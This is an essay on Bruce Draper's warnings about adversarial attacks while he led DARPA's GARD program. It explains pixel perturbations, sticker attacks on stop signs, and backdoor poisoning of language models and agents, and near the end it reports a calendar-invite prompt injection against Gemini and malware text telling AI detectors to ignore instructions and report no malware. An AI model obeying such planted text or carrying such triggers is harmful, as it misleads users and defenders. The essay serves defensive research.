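# Bruce Draper's public warnings about adversarial attacks on machine learning

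## Who Bruce Draper is and what he has said in public

Bruce Draper chairs the Department of Computer Science at Colorado State University and works on programs that recognize objects, faces and gestures in images. From 2019 to 2023 he worked at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, where he ran a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). Robustness here means how well an AI system keeps giving correct answers when someone tries to fool it. In a small number of releases and interviews from those years, Draper warned that very small changes can make such systems fail, and that the danger extends to civilian life as well as war.

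The systems he had in mind are machine learning models, which are programs that get their behavior from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote by hand. To train a model to recognize stop signs, engineers give it many labeled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Engineers never write down a rule for what counts as a stop sign, so there is no written rule to check. In *Demystifying AI*, a set of slides for an energy conference, Draper (2025) described AI as a data-processing engine that people train on massive amounts of data to predict the most likely output for a given input.

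An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input, surroundings or training data that makes it give a wrong output. Draper explained this most plainly in a radio interview, Federal News Network's *What happens if a hacker manages to mess up an artificial intelligence algorithm*. He said a vision program may recognize an object at many sizes and in many kinds of light, yet get it wrong because someone altered a few pixels in a way no person would notice. He compared this to camouflage meant to fool machines. The attacker can alter the recorded data, put a sticker on the real object, or tamper with the training examples.

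He also told Federal News Network how adversarial attacks differ from ordinary hacking. A hacker goes after an operating system or an application over a network, so every connected computer is a possible target. Adversarial attacks work only on machine learning programs, but they can reach programs that aren't connected to a network, since an attacker who controls what the camera sees doesn't have to break in.

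When the hosts of a 2023 Open Source Initiative podcast, *How to secure AI systems*, asked Draper about dangerous uses of AI, he left the question to regulators and ethicists. His program dealt with systems that an opponent has caused to malfunction, and he considered this separate from what people should be allowed to do with a system that works as intended.

### From face recognition to DARPA

Draper received his doctorate from the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 1993, joined Colorado State in 1996 and became a full professor there in 2010. The most cited paper on his CV, from 2010, presents a method for tracking an object through a video and had 4,555 citations by August 2025. Much of the other work listed there is on face recognition, and a good part of that is about measuring performance. It includes comparisons of competing recognition methods, a Colorado State system for evaluating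 face identification programs, and several public "challenge problems" on which research groups could test their work. He therefore already had experience with evaluation when he later argued that AI needed better testing.

Draper was less familiar with adversarial attacks. Judging by their titles, none of the twenty papers he singles out on his CV is about them, although Colorado State University's *Bruce Draper*, a page for journalists looking for experts, now lists the subject as a special expertise. He explained to the Open Source Initiative that he had been working where computer vision meets machine learning, and that the first attack papers came out of the same area. He then funded other people's work on the problem at DARPA.

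The US government set up DARPA after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, so that new technology would not take it by surprise again. DARPA does no research in house. Its program managers fund outside teams, mostly in universities and companies. Draper told the Open Source Initiative that no manager may stay longer than five years. The hope is that they will have a large effect quickly and then leave.

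GARD is one of five DARPA programs on Draper's CV. He created two of them, one on augmented-reality guidance for tasks such as aircraft repair and battlefield medicine, and the other on the mathematics of deep neural networks (the many-layered models behind most recent AI). He inherited the other three, including GARD. DOT&E's *RED* (2022), from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, also names him as lead of a program that is not on his CV, Reverse Engineering of Deceptions, which was meant to identify the tools behind falsified media and attacks on machine learning.

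### The program he took over

DARPA invited proposals for GARD on February 12, 2019, and listed Hava Siegelmann, another program manager, as the technical contact. The call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), describes attacks that were getting more complex while requiring less and less knowledge of the target system. It also describes a cycle in which researchers would publish a defense and others would publish a way around it, and mentions some recent theory suggesting that deep neural networks would always be open to such attacks.

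DARPA set three aims in response. The first was a theory of what makes a model vulnerable, because without one defenders could only react to attacks they had already seen. The second was a set of defenses meant to work against broad classes of attack instead of a single known attack. The third was a way to evaluate those defenses in realistic scenarios. DARPA planned 48 months of work in three phases. To prevent organizations from evaluating their own defenses, it barred any organization that was building defenses from also running the evaluation.

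Draper told the Open Source Initiative that he took over GARD shortly before the work began, because another manager "had just started this project up and had to leave DARPA unexpectedly." He didn't name the manager, but it was almost certainly Siegelmann, since she was the contact on the call. The work seems to have started around the beginning of 2020, because Draper told Federal News Network in early 2022 that GARD was about two years old and had about two years left. That fits both the 2024 end date he gave later and the four-year project that Intel and Georgia Tech announced when DARPA chose them to lead one of the teams (I-Connect007, *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks*).

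### Siegelmann's warning of 2019

DARPA's press release about GARD, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence*, is dated February 6, 2019, not 2020, and Siegelmann is the only person quoted in it. It is easy to credit to Draper by mistake because it covers his subject and his program.

Siegelmann said researchers had spent a decade making machine learning practical, and in doing so "we've rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities". She described the methods of attack as still in their infancy and wanted defenses in place before those methods matured and caused chaos in critical infrastructure. She pointed to the immune system as a model of what a good defense might look like, since it recognizes an attack, defeats it, and responds better the next time. The release also describes, in DARPA's own words rather than Siegelmann's, a self-driving car's model that read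 an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit.

Draper later used the same stop sign example and voiced much the same worry as Siegelmann, but confusing the two would obscure how much protection each was promising. Siegelmann said that machine learning must be made "incapable of being deceived." Draper sounded nearly as ambitious in early 2022, when he told Federal News Network that the idea was for no minor change, whether a sticker or a spatter of paint, to defeat a defended system. About a year later, he took a more modest position, telling the Open Source Initiative that he did not think any single defense could stay perfect forever and that he expected a game of cat and mouse.

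### His statements, 2021 to 2025

Draper's known public remarks on adversarial attacks consist of only six items, the first from March 2021 and the last from 2023. Trade coverage adds little to them; ExecutiveGov (2021), for instance, reprinted a quotation from a DARPA release.

In all six he was a serving official talking about a program that he ran. DARPA published two of them. In the others he was explaining GARD to outsiders and openly recruiting them; in the Open Source Initiative podcast alone, he gave out the address of the project's website several times. He also talked there about DARPA's mission and GARD's plans, so the conversation is hard to treat as a private citizen's opinion, even though the Initiative attaches a notice that its speakers' views are personal. Draper had a professional interest in people taking the problem seriously, though that doesn't make him wrong. To his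 credit, he volunteered facts that did not help his case, such as how few real attacks anyone had recorded.

The first item, DARPA's *The AI tutor* (March 11, 2021), is an episode of the agency's own podcast. Judging by the summary DARPA published with it, adversarial attacks were a side topic. Most of the summary is about Draper's other programs, including the one on guiding people through unfamiliar tasks. On deception, DARPA mentioned two of his programs and gave one example, in which people with ill intent feed an AI "poisoned data", leading it to bad inferences and actions.

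On December 21 of the same year, DARPA (2021) announced that it had opened GARD's testing tools to the public. This release was probably the easiest source for other outlets to use. Its alarming passages about self-driving vehicles and critical infrastructure are DARPA's own words, while every remark it attributes to Draper is about testing. He cited cryptography as a field that improved because its members let outsiders try to break their work, and he said that trust in a system often depends on knowing that a skilled evaluator has tested it "with the right tools and data."

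Two interviews followed within weeks. Miller (2022), in *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, interviewed him for Air & Space Forces Magazine, which published the piece on January 7. Draper said of attackers that "the goal is to fool an AI system—make it behave incorrectly." His examples were making a system misidentify faces and, more worrying for military readers, interfering with AI meant to detect conventional attacks. He also raised the problem of how buyers can know that AI from commercial suppliers is safe.

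The best short statement of Draper's case is his Federal News Network interview with the host Tom Temin. The transcript is undated, but the outlet's listings place it among stories from early January 2022. Temin suggested that the problem was just the old programmers' complaint of "garbage in, garbage out." Draper replied that an attacker throws in "one grain of sand in just the right spot to mess up the machinery," rather than garbage, and that if the attacker does it well, the victim never finds out. When Temin asked whether such attacks had really happened, Draper said that there were not very many known cases and that most amounted to mischief.

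By 2023 he was talking more about everyday life. ZDNet's *These experts are racing to protect AI from hackers* opens with Draper's new car, whose lane assistance and sign recognition he could imagine someone attacking. (The article is undated, but it discusses what early users of Microsoft's Bing Chat did with it, which suggests early 2023.) He told ZDNet that the benefits of AI were real and that people should take advantage of them while staying aware of the risks. He again conceded that adversarial attacks were rare, and said this was because conventional cyberattacks were still easier for bad actors. He expected that to change as companies got better at stopping conventional attacks and as AI spread into things worth attacking.

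Draper's fullest public statement is the podcast from the Open Source Initiative, the organization that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. It dates from 2023, when he had about half a year left at DARPA. He said that attacks had become a problem because AI had succeeded. For decades the challenge had been to make it work at all, and twenty years earlier a defense would have been pointless because AI "didn't do anything that was worth attacking." He said he was kept up at night by the possibility that an adversary could halt a city full of self-driving cars. He also said that practice had run ahead of theory, and that the field still had nothing like the measures that let cryptographers relate key length to security.

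Then he went back to Colorado, and the warnings more or less stop. By the time DARPA announced in spring 2024 that it had handed GARD's results to the Pentagon's AI office, other officials were speaking for the program, as ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024) shows. (The same article puts GARD's announcement in January 2022, nearly three years too late.)

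Draper's later public statements, made as a department chair, are broader and mostly more cheerful. Colorado State University's *CSU researchers examine the future of artificial intelligence* (2023), a special report published on August 31, links to two items built around him, one on the benefits and drawbacks of AI, with an emphasis on longer and healthier lives, and the other a glossary of common terms. At a campus event in March 2024, he argued for AI that augments people instead of replacing them, and told the audience to "buckle up" because more revolutions were coming within months and years. In the university's account of that day, the security warnings came from the chief information security officer of its IT division and were about phishing. Draper's slides from November 2025, the most recent public item, explain what AI is at an introductory level.

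## How altered inputs, stickers and poisoned data fool a model

The attacks that Draper described to Federal News Network require access to either the data stream going into the model, the scene in front of the camera, or the training data. He said that academic projects before GARD had mostly studied insiders who can change the data stream, and that GARD extended the work to stickers and poisoned data because those were practical threats too. Stickers have since been much less effective against commercial cars than they were in the laboratory, while the results on poisoned data have become more worrying.

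### Changing the data after the camera

A digital attack alters the data after the sensor has recorded it. The attacker needs access to the data and some knowledge of the model, either its internal numbers or a similar model to practice on. A simple example is a model that computes a single score. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a number called a weight and adds up the results. Mathematicians write this sum as w·x, where x is the list of pixel values and w is the list of weights. If the score is above a cutoff, the model labels the image "stop sign."

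Suppose the image has 100,000 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. The attacker wants to raise the score but will change no pixel by more than 0.01. That limit, usually written ε, is one percent of the range from black to white, which a person is unlikely to notice. The attacker does best by brightening every pixel with a positive weight and darkening every pixel with a negative one, always by the full 0.01. In symbols, the attacker adds ε·sign(w) to the image. Each pixel then adds only 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001, to the score, but all 100,000 changes raise it, so the total increase is 1.0.

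Now suppose someone changes every pixel by the same 0.01 but flips a coin to decide whether each one gets brighter or darker. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The remainder grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, so the score typically moves by about 0.00001 × √100,000, or 0.003. The two altered images would look the same to a person, but the first change moved the score about 300 times as far as the random one.

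This is what the host's "garbage in, garbage out" comparison missed. Random noise is garbage, and it barely moves the score. Draper's grain of sand is a change no bigger than the noise, but one that someone has chosen to fit the model's weights. (His image is slightly off in one respect. In the worked example the attacker touches every pixel, and what is small is the change to each one.)

The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. In general, the score moves by ε (the limit on the change to each pixel) times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels, so an attacker can move the score further on a larger image under the same limit. They tested this on a real model of this kind, which told handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The ε in that test was 0.25, large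 enough to make the changes visible, but people could still read the digits easily.

Because a deep neural network has no single list of weights to read off, Goodfellow and his co-authors calculated how much the network's error on a given image would grow if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. They then changed every pixel by ε in the direction that increased the error. In their best-known demonstration, an image network called GoogLeNet was 57.7% confident that a photograph showed a panda. After a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, it was 99.3% confident that the photograph showed a gibbon. On handwritten digits, again with the larger ε, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers, so an operator could not have relied on low confidence to spot the errors.

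Draper's comparison with camouflage fits the panda example, except that altering the photograph doesn't hide the panda from people. When the host brought up satellite images, Draper said an attacker could hide objects from the model or make it find objects that weren't there.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested how well a simple weighted sum describes a deep network. Many deep networks consist of a very large number of linear pieces. Within a small region of possible images, the network behaves like one weighted sum, but it switches to different weights once the image changes enough. If the linear explanation were strictly true, an image and its altered copy should lie on the same piece. The researchers computed every switch along the straight line between the two and found many. The line usually crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction did, and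 the slope varied so much along it that the slope at the original image was a poor guide to the rest. Networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer pieces, so they were closer to linear than ordinary ones, which counts against the idea that too much linearity is the problem.

The worked example shows how tiny changes can add up, and the method that Goodfellow and his co-authors drew from it does fool deep networks. But the example can't be used to predict how far a deep network's answer will move, and it probably doesn't fully explain why these networks are vulnerable. DARPA therefore had good reason to want a better theory from GARD.

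*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) raised a practical objection to worrying about digital attacks. Someone who can rewrite the pixels could simply swap in a different picture and would not need subtle changes. Subtle changes probably still matter because a person may also be looking. An analyst might notice a swapped satellite photograph but would not notice a one percent change. Where nobody looks at the data, the objection seems right, and the real problem is that an intruder got in. Draper made a related point about systems that analyze financial records, where an attacker would first have to get into the database.

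### Changing the scene

In a physical attack, the attacker alters the real object, which requires no access to the car, the camera or the network. It is harder in other ways, because the attacker can't alter the background and the camera will capture the object from many distances and angles and in different light. A one percent change in brightness may be lost when it is printed and photographed, so the change has to be large enough for the camera to detect and still look innocent to people.

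Evtimov, Eykholt and their co-authors tried to solve these problems for road signs. They photographed a sign from many positions and used a computer to search for one pattern that pushed the model toward a chosen wrong answer on average across all the photographs. The search penalized large changes and colors that a printer could not reproduce, and it could only alter pixels inside a fixed outline on the sign. They chose the outline by first running a search over the entire sign that penalized every pixel it used, which showed them the few regions that mattered most. They then covered those regions with black and white rectangles that could pass for abstract art or vandalism.

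The model classified a real stop sign with the stickers on it as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 laboratory photographs, taken from 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The team then drove toward the sign at up to 20 mph in a mostly empty parking lot, with a smartphone camera mounted on the car, and the model made the same error in 28 of 33 video frames, or 84.8%. The attack failed when the car was within about five feet of the sign, too late to stop. Stickers in the shape of the words "LOVE HATE" worked in only 10 of 15 photographs. Against a second model, rectangular stickers produced a wrong speed limit in 12 of 15 photographs and 28 of 32 frames.

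Neither model had been used in a product. The team trained the first to distinguish 17 kinds of American signs in images of 32 by 32 pixels, and it classified 91% of unaltered test images correctly. The second used a publicly available design and mostly German signs. The researchers had full knowledge of both models when they designed the stickers. They also cropped each video frame to the sign before giving it to the model, so the model never had to find the sign in a street scene. The model wasn't driving the car either.

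These details tended to get lost. In *Computer Scientists Work To Fix Easily Fooled AI*, a report for NPR, Temple-Raston told listeners that two stickers were enough "to make a self-driving car run a stop sign", which did not happen. She did add that the team knew exactly how the model worked. The stop-sign example in DARPA's 2019 press release almost certainly came from the same experiment. Draper's example of a sticker on a stop sign was an attack that researchers had really carried out, but only against their own models.

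At the end of 2017, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues reported a harder test in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, against a model that has to locate objects in a whole scene. New stickers made the model miss the stop sign in almost every frame until the camera was three or four feet away. The same stickers also fooled a model that the team had not designed them for, though less often. Makers of commercial cars don't publish their models, so an outsider has to design the stickers against a public model and hope that they also work on the car's.

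*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. This appears to be the first successful attack on a commercial product, but results from one system are weak evidence about cars in general.

The best evidence on whether stickers can hide a traffic sign from recent cars is a University of California, Irvine study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). The researchers borrowed or rented four cars. They agreed with the manufacturers not to say exactly which ones, only that the four are among five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. An attack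 succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, so the study measured sign recognition, not braking.

The team rebuilt three published attacks, including the one from the 2017 stop-sign experiment, and designed each against two public models. Testing them on the signs that each car could recognize gave 30 combinations, and the team ran each one three times. Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred from one research model to another. Both successful combinations fooled the same car's stop-sign recognition, but that car still recognized altered speed limit signs.

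One of those two successes was the 2017 attack, which still worked seven years later. So Draper's example carries over to at least one car on the market. The people who made the stickers did not need to know how that car's model worked, though they did need some luck in picking the car. The test was small, with three runs per combination at walking pace on a sunny roof, but it was much more than anyone had done before.

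Wang and colleagues think part of the explanation is a kind of memory. In three of the four cars, once the camera had seen a sign for as little as one second, the system kept the sign and its position in memory until the car had driven past, even when the researchers removed the sign and waited a minute. A sticker meant to hide a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the system might detect the sign. If it worked 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments, it would hide the sign throughout only about 35% of the time. A fake sign has to be detected only once, so one that fools the camera just 10% of the time at each of ten such moments would succeed about 65% of the time.

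Some attacks with claimed success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less when the team counted only cases where the sign stayed hidden throughout, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. Memory can't fully explain what happened on the roof, though, because the car that the stickers fooled was one of the three with a memory, and the car without one resisted every attack. Differences between the public models and the cars' own models probably explain much of the result.

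UC Irvine's announcement (2025) is more alarming than the tests justify. It opens with the claim that stickers on stop or speed limit signs can confuse self-driving vehicles, but none of the hiding attacks worked on a speed limit sign in any of the four cars. Wang's comment in the announcement that the memory feature made faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected" deserves more attention, because a car that brakes hard for a stop sign that isn't there is also dangerous.

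### Changing the training data

Poisoning happens before the model is finished. The attacker needs to get some examples into the training data, but then needs no access to the model or its makers. In the most worrying form, the attacker plants a hidden trigger, a feature that appears in the poisoned examples together with the behavior the attacker wants. If the trigger reliably predicts the right output in the training examples, the model will learn to depend on it. The finished model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger.

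Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a case where adding clean training data made poisoned data more effective. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits and included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all wrongly labeled as 7. They also included correctly labeled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network called them 7 only 9.8% of the time. Then they added 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch and trained again. This time the network called the patched images 7 in 60.5% of cases, but almost never did so for images without the patch.

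This probably happened because every 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the first training set carried both the patch and the label 7, so the data didn't show whether the label depended on the patch or the digit's shape. The clean images ruled out the shape. Clarke and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. Inspecting training data one batch at a time can therefore miss a problem, since a batch that looks harmless when tested alone can become harmful when mixed with good data.

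The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs matters most for language models, because companies train them on huge amounts of text from the public internet, where anyone can post. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training text. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), even 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, which would be hard to add unnoticed.

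Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, showed that larger models don't need more poisoned documents to be compromised, at least for a simple attack. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). They added poisoned documents to the training data so that a trigger phrase would make the model produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

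A model that talks nonsense when it sees a particular phrase is little more than a nuisance. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behavior, and argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training set, not writing enough of them. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and found that further training on clean text alone gradually weakened it. This doesn't contradict the digit experiment, where the clean examples were mixed in with the poisoned ones and closely resembled them. The team also tested a more harmful behavior at a later stage of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. There too, whether a trigger could switch off the refusals depended much more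 on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

A newer study suggests that later clean training may not be much of a safeguard. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text on which they first trained three models, then trained each one further on entirely clean data to turn it into an agent that operates a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 13.1% of test prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the other kind, even the largest model reached only 10.5%.

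Three models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, are not enough to show that the trend continues up to the systems people use today. The 0.1% poisoning rate is also hundreds of times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of the earlier study's largest models. But when Hu and colleagues cut the rate to 0.0005%, the attack still sometimes worked on their largest model. After the first stage of training, the poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on ordinary tests of ability, so a developer who checked only those scores would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

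## Why he says military and civilian systems are both at risk

Draper's case depends more on what people have started to use AI for than on any one kind of attack. On the Open Source Initiative podcast, he compared a bad film recommendation with a car whose brakes someone has disabled. A bad recommendation doesn't kill anyone, and he thought this was one reason Silicon Valley had put so little work into defense. He expected AI to take over more jobs in which mistakes can kill, because it is cheap, works well and is very safe as long as nobody attacks it. His nightmare was that everyone would depend on such systems while they were still easy to fool.

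The trend Draper described is real, but his examples fit his argument only loosely. Besides self-driving cars, he mentioned trains that are already "pretty much completely digitally controlled." Digital control isn't the same as machine learning. A train that follows rules written by programmers is open to ordinary hacking, but not to the attacks Draper described, which he said work only on machine learning programs. His example of the brakes has a similar problem. Someone who disables a car's brakes has probably hacked the car, whereas fooling its camera leaves the brakes working but keeps the car from detecting a need to use them.

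Draper told the Open Source Initiative that some systems could be deployed with weaker defenses, but that safety-critical ones needed the best defenses available.

### Why the armed forces can't stay out of it

Keeping its most sensitive computers off public networks doesn't protect an army from attacks that come in through a camera. Keeping its models secret makes such attacks harder to prepare, but secrecy is hard to maintain for a model inside a drone that the enemy might capture, and harder still for one in a product that anyone can buy.

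When the Federal News Network host asked about the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's interest in machine vision, Draper gave the example of satellite images, in which an attacker could hide objects or invent them. Invented objects are probably easier to catch, because an analyst who checks the image may see that nothing is there, whereas nobody has a reason to check when an object is hidden. Draper's claim that victims of a good attack never find out fits hidden objects well but car crashes less well, since people notice crashes, although investigators could easily blame something else.

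DARPA continued to warn of the military risk after Draper left. In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said at a think tank event that a specially made sticker might lead a model to miss an object completely or to "misclassify that tank as a school bus" (CSIS, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024). He added that the attacker would need knowledge of the algorithm, and he didn't claim that anyone had done this to a military system.

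The Pentagon went further in its budget documents, warning that deception could let adversaries "take control of autonomous systems," according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. The evidence for stickers supports only the claim that they can cause a model to make a mistake, which is much less than taking control of a vehicle.

Draper links military and civilian systems partly through purchasing. He told Federal News Network that the military trains some of its own models but more often acquires them from elsewhere, so a weakness in a commercial product can end up in a military one. Turek described the same route at CSIS, saying that selling DARPA-funded technology commercially is sometimes the most efficient way to get it into the Defense Department. A company with other customers can pay for upkeep that the department might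 struggle to fund.

Other officials had similar worries. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported Draper's remarks alongside a warning from NATO's David van Weel that Western militaries risked unforeseen consequences by adopting AI made for the commercial market. It also quoted Lt. Gen. Mary O'Brien, the US Air Force's cyber policy chief, on AI that helps people make decisions. If an adversary could inject any uncertainty into that process, she said, "we're kind of dead in the water." By that standard, an attack wouldn't have to work often, because a few well-known failures might be enough to make troops stop trusting a system that was usually right.

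This part of the argument is convincing, and it gives the Pentagon a reason to care about commercial AI even if no enemy ever attacks a civilian.

### The city full of self-driving cars

Draper's other link between the two is that an enemy could do military damage by attacking civilians' property. He asked the Open Source Initiative's listeners to imagine a city in the near future where a large share of the cars drive themselves. An adversary could tie up any major city by making these privately owned cars crash all over it, without attacking a military target. He said DARPA had to care about defending these cars too, because its mission is to protect the country.

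He didn't explain how the adversary would do it. Stickers seem a poor choice because somebody would have to put them up at many intersections, and most of the sticker attacks in the UC Irvine tests failed on commercial cars. A saboteur could cause accidents and traffic jams with a few fake stop signs, but could also cause them by using a few parked trucks.

The scenario is more plausible if thousands of cars share one model. An attacker who poisoned that model's training data could plant the same weakness in every car, and would then only need a trigger that all the cars would see. No public case comes close to this, and planting the weakness would be hard. An attacker could also break into the system that sends software updates to the cars, but that would be conventional hacking, and even a model that no sticker could fool wouldn't prevent it. The risk therefore depends less on how many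 self-driving cars a city has than on how many of them rely on the same model and supplier.

### Getting ahead of the attackers

Draper used the history of computer security to argue for spending money on defense now, even though attacks are rare and the worst scenario is still hypothetical. He told the Open Source Initiative that people connected the world's computers before they had thought much about malicious users, and that defenders have been catching up ever since, partly because so many old systems lack the latest protection. AI wasn't yet as widespread as conventional software, he said, so there was still time to distribute defenses before large-scale attacks began, though he thought "inoculate" was too strong a word for this.

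This is a good argument for starting early, since replacing a model in millions of finished products is slow and expensive. But anyone who builds defenses before the attacks arrive has to guess what the attacks will look like. Draper's examples were mostly about images, while much of the trouble since then has come from language models that read text written by strangers. Companies released these models widely before solving that problem, so for chatbots, at least, the industry has largely repeated the history Draper wanted it to avoid.

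### The attack on a malware detector

Draper's main evidence that attacks had already moved from academic papers into practice was a story about antivirus software. He told the Open Source Initiative that a company, spelled "Syvance" in the transcript but almost certainly Cylance, used AI to decide whether software was malicious. As early as 2017, he said, makers of malicious software worked out how to fool the AI and then attacked the company's customers. The public record of the Cylance attack differs from his account on the date and the culprits.

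Security researchers at Skylight Cyber made the attack public on July 18, 2019. In *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), they explained that Cylance's product scored each file from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign). They took the software apart and found that the score depended heavily on strings, the readable text inside a program. They also found that Cylance had made an exception for a popular video game, later revealed as *Rocket League*, and guessed that the model might have learned to treat text from it as a sign that a file was benign. So they copied the game's strings onto the end of a well-known hacking tool, which raised the tool's score from −852 to 999.

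The same trick worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Skylight Cyber described its staff as "not AI experts."

BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, said the trick was not a universal bypass and affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. Cylance's own tests found a success rate of 50%, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a US government-sponsored group that tracks software flaws. The group still judged that unsophisticated attackers could use the method, since they only had to add text to a file. Cylance issued a patch within three days, but in September Skylight Cyber said the trick still worked on the home edition.

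MITRE ATLAS (2026), a public collection of attacks on AI systems, lists the case as an exercise by Skylight Cyber, not a criminal incident. (MITRE is a nonprofit that does research for the US government and worked on GARD.) Draper may have had another attack in mind, but if so, there is no obvious public record of it. He also told the story as part of the reason DARPA decided to act. The Cylance disclosure can't have been part of that reason, because DARPA had invited proposals for GARD five months earlier.

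His mistake matters because a demonstration by researchers is much weaker evidence than a crime. The Cylance case still supports him in other ways, because it involved a commercial security product instead of a model built for an experiment, and the attackers changed only the input. The CERT Coordination Center also expected no easy solution, because it saw the flaw as one instance of a weakness common to machine learning. It thought the features left in the patched model would almost certainly be enough for attackers to try again.

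### What the incident records show

When Draper conceded on Federal News Network that known attacks were few and mostly mischief, he referred listeners to MITRE's collection of case studies, which was then very small. MITRE ATLAS's *October 2021* (2021), an update note from about three months before the interview, gives a total of 15 case studies. MITRE now classes 11 of those as exercises, in which people attacked a system to show that they could, and four as incidents.

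Draper was right about the number of cases, but he slightly understated how serious they could be. "Mischief" is a fair word for one of the four, in which Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse in 2016. It doesn't fit the case in which two people in China hijacked the camera input to get past a facial recognition system at Shanghai's tax office and fraudulently collected $77 million. The other two cases were a flood of altered ransomware samples on a virus-sharing site and a security lapse at the face recognition company Clearview AI.

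The collection has since doubled in size, but that does not mean attacks have doubled. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) puts the total at 33 in September 2025, and by July 2026 it was 68. Of the 35 additions, 27 were exercises and only eight were incidents. Some of the growth also reflects a greater effort to collect cases. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, say that a joint project with companies such as Microsoft and CrowdStrike added more than 20 case studies, and that MITRE now updates the collection monthly.

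Most of the recent cases involve chatbots and AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. A common method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. In one exercise listed by MITRE ATLAS, researchers put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Google's Gemini about upcoming events, Gemini read the title, and a later reply from the user, even "Thanks", could trigger the instructions. The researchers used this to control windows, lights and a boiler in a connected home. The attack worked through inputs alone and had physical effects, much as Draper had warned, but it used text instead of stickers or altered pixels.

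The 2025 case that most resembles Draper's malware story is a program called Skynet. Its author included a message telling any AI malware detector to ignore its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Researchers at the security company Check Point tested the message on several models, and it didn't work.

Attackers tried to fool or misdirect a model in only about half of the 18 incidents. In most of the others, criminals stole passwords or computing power, hid ordinary malware in AI software, or used AI as a tool. None of the 68 cases involves a road vehicle or a weapon.

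The collection is certainly incomplete. It leaves out the tests in which researchers fooled commercial cars, and armed forces have good reasons to keep their failures secret. It also can't include attacks that nobody noticed. But this doesn't justify assuming that there are many hidden attacks, because the record would look the same if there were none. The collection supports Draper's more cautious claim that attacks happen and have cost people money, but doesn't yet support his fear of attacks that kill.

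### Whether laboratory attacks matter in the field

Researchers who demonstrate adversarial attacks usually have advantages that an enemy would lack, so there is room to doubt the warning even if every experiment is sound. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) acknowledges that demonstrations have "mostly been done in lab conditions," with complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings, and that the results may not show how well attacks would work in real operations. DARPA had a reason to stress this gap, since it was announcing SABER, a new program to test military systems under more realistic conditions, but the admission is still striking because it came six years after the agency launched GARD.

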